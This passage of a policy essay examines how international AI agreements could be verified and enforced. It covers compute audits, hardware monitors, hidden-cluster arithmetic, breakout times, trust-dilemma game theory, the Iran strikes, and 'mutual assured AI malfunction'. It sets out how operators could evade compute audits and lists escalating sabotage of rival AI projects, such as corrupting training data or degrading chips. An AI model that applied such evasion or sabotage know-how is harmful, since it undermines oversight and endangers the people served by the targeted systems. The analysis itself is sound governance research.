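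Inspections could expose many secrets. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks, the computer scientist Mark Daley writes that inspectors might learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites are used for national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between monitoring and secrecy in earlier arms control.

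### Records of what the chips compute

A complete inventory still does not show what the chips are doing. A simple way to find out is to account for their time. A data centre with 30,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours a day. If its operator reports that 500,000 went to answering customers' questions, it has to explain the other 220,000.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to publish regular accounts of how they allocate their compute and have outside auditors check them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out how companies could log each computing job. They concluded that companies determined to evade a slowdown could get around the basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

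Rival governments would want evidence that does not depend on the operator's own logs. Recording devices on a cluster's network cables could provide it:

1. The device calculates hashes of the data that passes through, like the hashes proposed for records of drone attacks. The operator keeps the data.
2. The operator declares what the cluster computed.
3. Inspectors choose parts of the declared work and check them against the stored hashes.
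4. They rerun those parts on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results.

If the results match, the cluster probably did that part of the work as declared. The inspectors also need to know that no data bypassed the device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster to check this. Other engineers would put the monitor inside the chip or seal the chip in a tamper-proof case.

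None of this is ready for use between rivals. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think checks on data centres could become possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Someone would have to build and install the recording hardware, and both sides would have to inspect the data centre that reruns the work.

These records are the most sensitive, because they can contain training methods, customers' questions and military data. Harack and colleagues would protect them by having the shared data centre report only whether the work complied. Daley warns that even such reports can reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Future AI might also extract more from stored records than anyone can today. The inspected state should therefore be able to check what the equipment collects, keeps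 and passes on. No one yet knows whether engineers can guarantee this against a hostile government.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Workers on a secret project can reveal it even if its building looks ordinary. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective ways to find one. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, he suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

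Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows. An official from the researcher's country might oversee the conversation to prevent abuse, but this could intimidate a researcher who wanted to report their own government. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening.

Witness testimony requires no new technology. A credible witness can prove that a project exists and explain its purpose, which no satellite can do. But a lack of witnesses is only weak evidence that no secret project exists, and those who do come forward may also disclose legitimate secrets. Testimony will become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will need to know about a secret project.

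### Which restrictions Scher considers checkable

Scher's June 2026 study lists 28 possible measures for checking restrictions on AI research. It does not sort the restrictions into checkable and uncheckable ones or give a confidence rating for each measure. Scher leaves open what states should ban and is "uncertain" how easily they could verify a ban.

According to the study, some limits would be easier to check than others. If states banned all new training, inspectors at a known data centre would only have to tell training from the ordinary use of finished models. A ban on research into better AI chips would be easier to check because there are few chip factories and few suppliers of design software. Restrictions on better training data would be harder to check because experts would first have to define what counts as an improvement.

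Small experiments with new algorithms are hardest to detect because many need only a few chips. Scher proposes detecting them indirectly. Researchers who secretly discover a better method may want to train a model with it on a large, monitored cluster, where software could examine the training code and flag unfamiliar methods without showing inspectors the rest of the code.

A ban would also discourage most law-abiding people from working on the most advanced AI. Scher guesses that such work would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Secret data centres would remain the greatest difficulty, because they could run experiments and, once AI can do the research itself, the AI that replaces human researchers.

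### The arithmetic of a hidden cluster

The longer the owner of a secret data centre is willing to wait, the smaller it could be. As an example, we take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the former American reporting threshold, and assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. This is less than half of what an H100 can do in favourable conditions, because chips in a large run spend time waiting for data and for one another.

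A training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish in about 97 days, while 1,000 chips would need about eight years.

Better training methods shorten the wait. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the time needed to train an equally capable model falls as follows:

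| Cluster | Starting today | Starting in one year | Starting in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 chips | 97 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 10,000 chips | 290 days | 97 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 chips | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 320 days |

A cluster of 10,000 chips is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find, and it could already finish the training run within a year. The smallest cluster that could do this shrinks from about 7,900 chips today to 880 in two years and about 100 in four, which would fit in a shipping container.

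The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If it only doubled each year, a run started two years from now would still take 1,000 chips two years. A ban on research might slow the gains, and a secret team would have to learn about the better methods or discover them itself. But newer chips are faster than the ones assumed here.

The secret model would only match what 10²⁶ operations can produce today. It would be out of date by the time it was finished if everyone else kept advancing, but it could be far ahead if they obeyed a cap. Cheating is therefore more valuable under a strict cap, and it takes a smaller cluster. For example, 100 chips could exceed the draft superintelligence agreement's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 290 days, so satellites alone could not enforce that cap.

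A violator may be able to carry out a forbidden run inside a declared data centre, without a secret building. If auditors could not account for 6 percent of the computing power in a data centre with 500,000 chips, the company could use that share, equal to 30,000 chips, to complete the run in 97 days. Dean and Larsen's margin of error might be acceptable for slowing a company's research, but it would be too large to rule out a single forbidden run.

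### How much certainty is enough

No monitoring system can prove that there is no secret cluster, so governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

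An AI agreement would raise the same questions about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to detect, how likely they must be to find it, and how soon. Daley expects that a government that fears spying will restrict access, and that the remaining doubt will give opponents at home and abroad a reason to demand more access. Meeting their demands would then increase the fear of spying.

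Daley considers an agreement less demanding than a cap. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size and allow monitoring of it, but could continue to develop AI. Each would get warning of the other's progress. They would still have to look for undeclared runs, and a country that expected a lasting advantage from a secret lead would have little reason to join.

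Joint tests could settle some technical disputes before negotiations begin. For the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. Even good instruments may not be enough. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) points out that the main obstacles to checking nuclear agreements have been political rather than technical.

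### What monitoring misses about military AI

Monitoring can show that someone trained a large model, but usually not why. Inspectors who read the training data might find signs of a military purpose, but an army could add its own data later in a much smaller training run.

Many military models don't need a large training run. Suppose that retraining a vision model to recognise armoured vehicles takes 10¹⁹ operations, one ten-millionth of the large run. A single chip with the speed assumed above would finish in about seven hours, and neither satellite images nor electricity records would reveal it. The finished model could then steer a drone while running on a cheap module that no register of advanced chips would include.

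Harack and colleagues are much more optimistic about checking data centres than about checking AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect severe political obstacles. A limit on chips and training would therefore not make it easier for states to check each other's drones.

The size of a training run is also an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Some models perform better when they use more computing power on each question, so they can gain new abilities without further training. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for the near future rather than a lasting measure of capability.

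### Military data centres

Large military clusters are visible from outside, but governments have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Panda warns that writers on AI often confuse the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of civilian nuclear plants with arms control treaties, under which rivals check each other's weapons. Under an AI agreement, international inspectors could check commercial data centres as the agency checks civilian plants, but rivals would need to check each other's military data centres, and those checks would depend on what each side is willing to show the other.

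The two types of data centre also overlap. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve ordinary customers, intelligence analysts and a weapons programme. Inspectors therefore could not avoid military secrets by visiting only companies. Governments could move secret work to separate buildings, but this would be expensive and would show rivals where that work takes place.

An exemption for military sites would make the agreement easier to sign but much easier to evade. A country allowed to keep one closed cluster of 10,000 chips could complete the run of 10²⁶ operations in 290 days. A smaller exemption would be safer at first, but with threefold yearly gains, even 1,000 chips could complete the run within a year if it started two years from now.

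Measuring electricity at the edge of a closed site might offer a compromise. At about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the run of 2.9 million chip-days uses roughly 70 gigawatt-hours, however many chips share the work. If a trusted meter showed that a site had used only 7 gigawatt-hours in a year, its chips could have done at most about a tenth of the run. Inspectors would learn this without entering the building or seeing any data. They would have to adjust the calculation for more efficient chips and make sure the site had no other source of power.

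The meter's readings would not show whether an army was training a model or running a finished one. An army that ran thousands of AI agents to analyse intelligence might use as much electricity as one training a new model. States would then have to limit both activities together or let inspectors see more. The readings could also reveal military plans, since a sudden rise in consumption might show that an army was preparing an operation. Governments could delay releasing the readings to protect such plans, but a delay of several months might be long enough to finish a forbidden training run.

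## Enforcement and the incentives to comply

No higher authority can punish a government that breaks an arms control agreement, so the other parties have to respond themselves. Their options depend largely on how much time they have.

### Breakout times compared

A state can break a rule on use almost at once if its weapons already carry the necessary software. Most limits on chips and training take much longer to break:

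| Breach | What the violator still has to do | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Drones attack without an operator's approval | Change a setting | Minutes to days |
| Someone steals or publishes secret weights | Copy a file | Minutes to hours |
| A company diverts 30,000 declared chips to a forbidden training run | Run the chips | 97 days |
| A state trains the same model on 10,000 hidden chips | Gather the chips and run them | 290 days or more |
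| A state under embargo replaces foreign chips with its own | Build factories | Years |

Both training times are for a run of 10²⁶ operations. Controls on model weights are the exception among capability controls, because a thief who has reached the file has little left to do.

Suppose monitors have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a secret training run, and other governments need three months to respond. If the run uses 10,000 chips, monitors must notice it within the first 200 days for governments to stop it in time, and they have about a 77 percent chance of doing so. If it uses 30,000 chips, they must notice it within the first week, and their chance falls to about 5 percent. If training methods keep becoming three times as efficient each year, the same run started two years from now would take 32 days on 10,000 chips, so the response would come too late even if monitors noticed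 the run on the first day.

If a commander breaks a rule on the use of military AI by changing drones' settings on the eve of an offensive, other states can only punish the breach afterwards. They then need evidence strong enough to persuade third countries to help punish the violator. The victim of a forbidden drone attack may also have little left to threaten, since it is already at war with the violator. Limits on training depend on early detection, and even a weak suspicion about a data centre is useful because governments can demand an inspection while the training continues.

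### Why a state might comply anyway

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that an agreement not to build superintelligence would need little enforcement. In their view, a race would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI. It would also give whoever ran the winning project enough power to overturn their own country's democracy. A government that understood this would want to race only if it thought its rival was racing.

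Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even far from perfect monitoring could give enough reassurance.

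The result depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would show restraint before doing so itself. If racing alone were worth 12, the state would race whatever its rival did. This second case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating even though both would be better off if neither did.

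Governments may disagree about which game describes their situation. Dodge and Hochberg consider a lead in AI essential to national power, which implies a game close to the prisoner's dilemma. Even a government that fears superintelligence might race to build it. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own system but a 20 percent risk that China will build one if the United States holds back.

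For military uses, the rule on nuclear launch resembles a trust dilemma, because a state that automated the decision would endanger itself. Requiring human approval for drone strikes when communications are jammed is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since an army gains from autonomous drones whether or not its enemy has them. Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to such weapons. They would leave military drones to separate agreements and expect arms control for AI in general to fail.

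### Reciprocity and reputation

When a state breaks a rule on use, its enemy can do the same. This threat helped to prevent gas warfare between armies in the Second World War, but the law limits such retaliation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a serious breach by one party generally allows the others to suspend the treaty, except for humanitarian provisions that protect people. If an enemy's drones killed civilians, an army would therefore still be legally bound by its own duties to civilians.

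Reciprocity has a different drawback under a cap on training. If one country exceeds the cap, the others can resume training, which might restore the balance of power. But if the cap was meant to keep anyone from losing control of a superintelligence, resuming training would increase the danger.

Concern for reputation can encourage governments to comply with limits on both uses and capabilities. A government known to cheat will find it harder to get concessions in later talks, but only if others can prove what it did. A secret data centre is good evidence once someone finds it, but a government that breaks the rules through a drone setting that leaves no trace will suffer little harm to its reputation. A government may also accept that harm if it believes its survival is at stake.

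### Courts and compensation

Criminal courts can support rules on use by punishing individuals who commit war crimes, but they have no role in limiting who owns AI chips. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who deliberately sends a drone against civilians could meet that standard, but one who approves an AI system's mistaken recommendation after 20 seconds may not, even if such carelessness kills hundreds of people. The statute also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but software does not count as a subordinate. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

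State responsibility does not depend on what an individual intended. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whoever or whatever chose the target, and may owe compensation. The same body of law applies to any treaty, including one on chips, and lets an injured state respond with proportionate measures short of force. But the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority, and judgments usually come years after the breach.

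### Sanctions and denial of supply

Economic sanctions can punish either kind of breach. In Asterisk, Robichaud judges that sanctions have a mixed record against determined nuclear programmes but have deterred other states from starting one. They work best when many countries join in, so governments seek the support of the UN Security Council. The United States, China and Russia matter most for military AI, and each can veto the council's decisions, so the council could not impose sanctions on any of them. It could act against a smaller state if all three agreed.

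Suppliers can also stop selling chips. This suits capability controls best, because a country without its own chip industry cannot quickly replace them. Cutting off sales could also punish a country for breaking a rule on use. An army caught using forbidden drones might lose access to data-centre chips, although it could still use the drones it already had.

A cut-off normally affects only future deliveries. Hendrycks and colleagues propose expiring authorisations for chips, which would extend a cut-off to equipment already sold. Chips could also be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, so that a buyer could not secretly combine them into a larger cluster. Buyers would have a strong reason to look for chips without these features.

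### What force achieved in Iran

Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Iran has since become the largest test of nonproliferation by force. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left that agreement in 2018. By June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. According to Scientific American, this was enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further.

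That month the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and on 12 June Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that day. The United States later joined the attack.

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Early estimates of the effect varied widely. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* contrasts the US defence secretary's claim that the strikes had obliterated the programme with a leaked intelligence report that Iran could have a weapon in nine months.

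The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. An analysis in The Jerusalem Post notes that American forces bombed almost no nuclear sites in about 40 days of fighting, and takes this as a sign that Iran had made no progress since the 2025 strikes. The specialists interviewed in *Enriched uranium stockpile undercuts Trump claim of Iran's 'essential denuclearization'* (Jacobson, 2026) agree that those strikes set the programme back, and in August 2026 they thought it unlikely that Iran had a working enrichment plant. But they saw no further damage to its nuclear capabilities from the second war, and one estimated that Iran still had enough enriched uranium for a dozen or more weapons over time.

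Force therefore delayed the programme by more than a year, though some of the delay may reflect Iran's own decision not to rebuild quickly. It also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the agency in late June 2025, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The uranium enriched to 60 percent remains unaccounted for.

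Iran blames the attacks for its non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks do not explain the board's first finding, which came before them. France, Germany, Britain and the United States reply in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspections. Iran's president has offered to accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

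The attacks may also have strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told Jacobson that Iran is probably more motivated than ever to get one in order to deter further attacks. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that parliament is now discussing leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only Iran's leaders know what they have decided.

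Sanctions have not restored access either. The Security Council reinstated six older resolutions against Iran in 2025. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the council again, with China, Russia and Niger opposed. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the council is unlikely to act because China and Russia can veto action.

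Bombing a data centre would destroy chips that a country under embargo might need years to replace. But a model's weights could survive on a drive in another city, and would be even harder for inspectors to find than uranium. An attack would therefore have to come before a dangerous model was finished. It would also be much riskier against a country with nuclear weapons, which could retaliate in ways that Iran could not.

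### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI, with or without a treaty. If one state came close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear either a system that nobody controlled or an opponent strong enough to dictate terms, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that foresaw the sabotage would not seek dominance this way. The theory's name, "mutual assured AI malfunction", is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

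Rivals could increase the pressure in steps:

1. They spy on the developer's staff, messages and data centres.
2. They secretly damage the project, for example by corrupting its training data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly use cyberattacks against data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They bomb the data centres or power plants.
5. They threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

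Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect itself. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that such a project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such defences, just as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable.

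Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the theory into three claims and assumes the United States is in the lead. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If that is true, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay the American project by at least six months, and if they would, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. This implies about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show how heavily the theory depends on how both governments would act.

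The first objection is that red lines are hard to draw for AI development. A developer can add chips and automate research gradually, so a rival may never see an obvious moment to act, as it would with a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance which response they would consider at each stage. Delaney points out that an unclear line can also deter, since Russia is more careful near NATO airspace even though it doesn't know exactly when NATO would shoot down a plane. But a government is also more likely to cross an unclear line by mistake.

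A rival may also fail to notice the danger. Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might recognise a breakthrough too late. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems could eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a project complied. They prefer covert sabotage, but if a developer mistakes it for an ordinary software fault, the attack delays the project without serving as a warning to stop.

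The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Data centres serve both the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on one could look like the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using cyberattacks before bombs, placing data centres far from cities, and using inspections to spare those that serve only consumers. These measures would save lives and prevent some misunderstandings, but the attacked state would still have reasons to retaliate. It might also keep inspectors out of the damaged sites, as Iran did, and the attackers would then know less about what survived.

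The threat of sabotage could help enforce a cap on training. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch as one way to make the standoff more stable. The threat of sabotage would do little to enforce rules on use, because disabling any single facility would not make an army's officers check their targets.

### What the holders of AI could offer

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that gave up nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but without a deadline. Robichaud notes that the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

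The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its members enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, so a country can come very close to a bomb without breaking the rules. Sharing AI for civilian use would carry a similar risk, because an army can use the same general-purpose model as a hospital.

The holders of AI could offer supervised chips, access to models over the internet, or military protection. They could also accept limits on their own training, which would answer the complaint that they only restrict others. Remote access to models would be safest for them, because they would keep the weights and could stop misuse. That control also makes remote access a poor guarantee for the recipient. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone, and a country that had given up its own AI in return for such access would have had no say. Chips on the recipient's territory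 would be harder to take away, but also harder for the supplier to control.

China objects to controls run by a few suppliers. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. But China does not reject export controls altogether, since it has its own, including on rare earths.

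Many developing countries have similarly complained that nuclear suppliers restrict access to peaceful technology, which these countries regard as a right under the treaty. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, made an exception for India, which had never joined the treaty. This gave countries that had joined reason to question what they had gained by doing so.

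In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution, sponsored by more than 140 countries, that called for helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Their support shows that they want access to AI, but not whether they would accept inspections in return. An offer that included chips, training for engineers and a vote on the rules would probably have a better chance of being accepted than one that only listed prohibitions.

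### Groups that have nothing to lose

Reciprocity and reputation do little to restrain terrorists, since many have no territory to retaliate against or reputation for restraint to protect. The remaining option is to control what such groups can obtain. Hendrycks and colleagues' theory of deterrence also depends on these controls, because a group with a large stock of chips might not fear sabotage.

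Governments can make one another responsible for the groups on their territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups, partly through criminal laws and export controls. A similar rule for AI could require states to guard the weights of dangerous models, prosecute people who steal them and investigate suspicious chip sales. Other governments could then hold a state to account if it failed to do so, though a state too weak to police its territory would be unable to comply.

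When a group uses a model on a company's servers, the company can close the group's account as soon as it notices misuse, though the group may need only minutes to open another. A downloaded model has no account to close, and the group may already have carried out an attack by the time the police identify its members. The decision to publish the weights therefore matters more than later enforcement.
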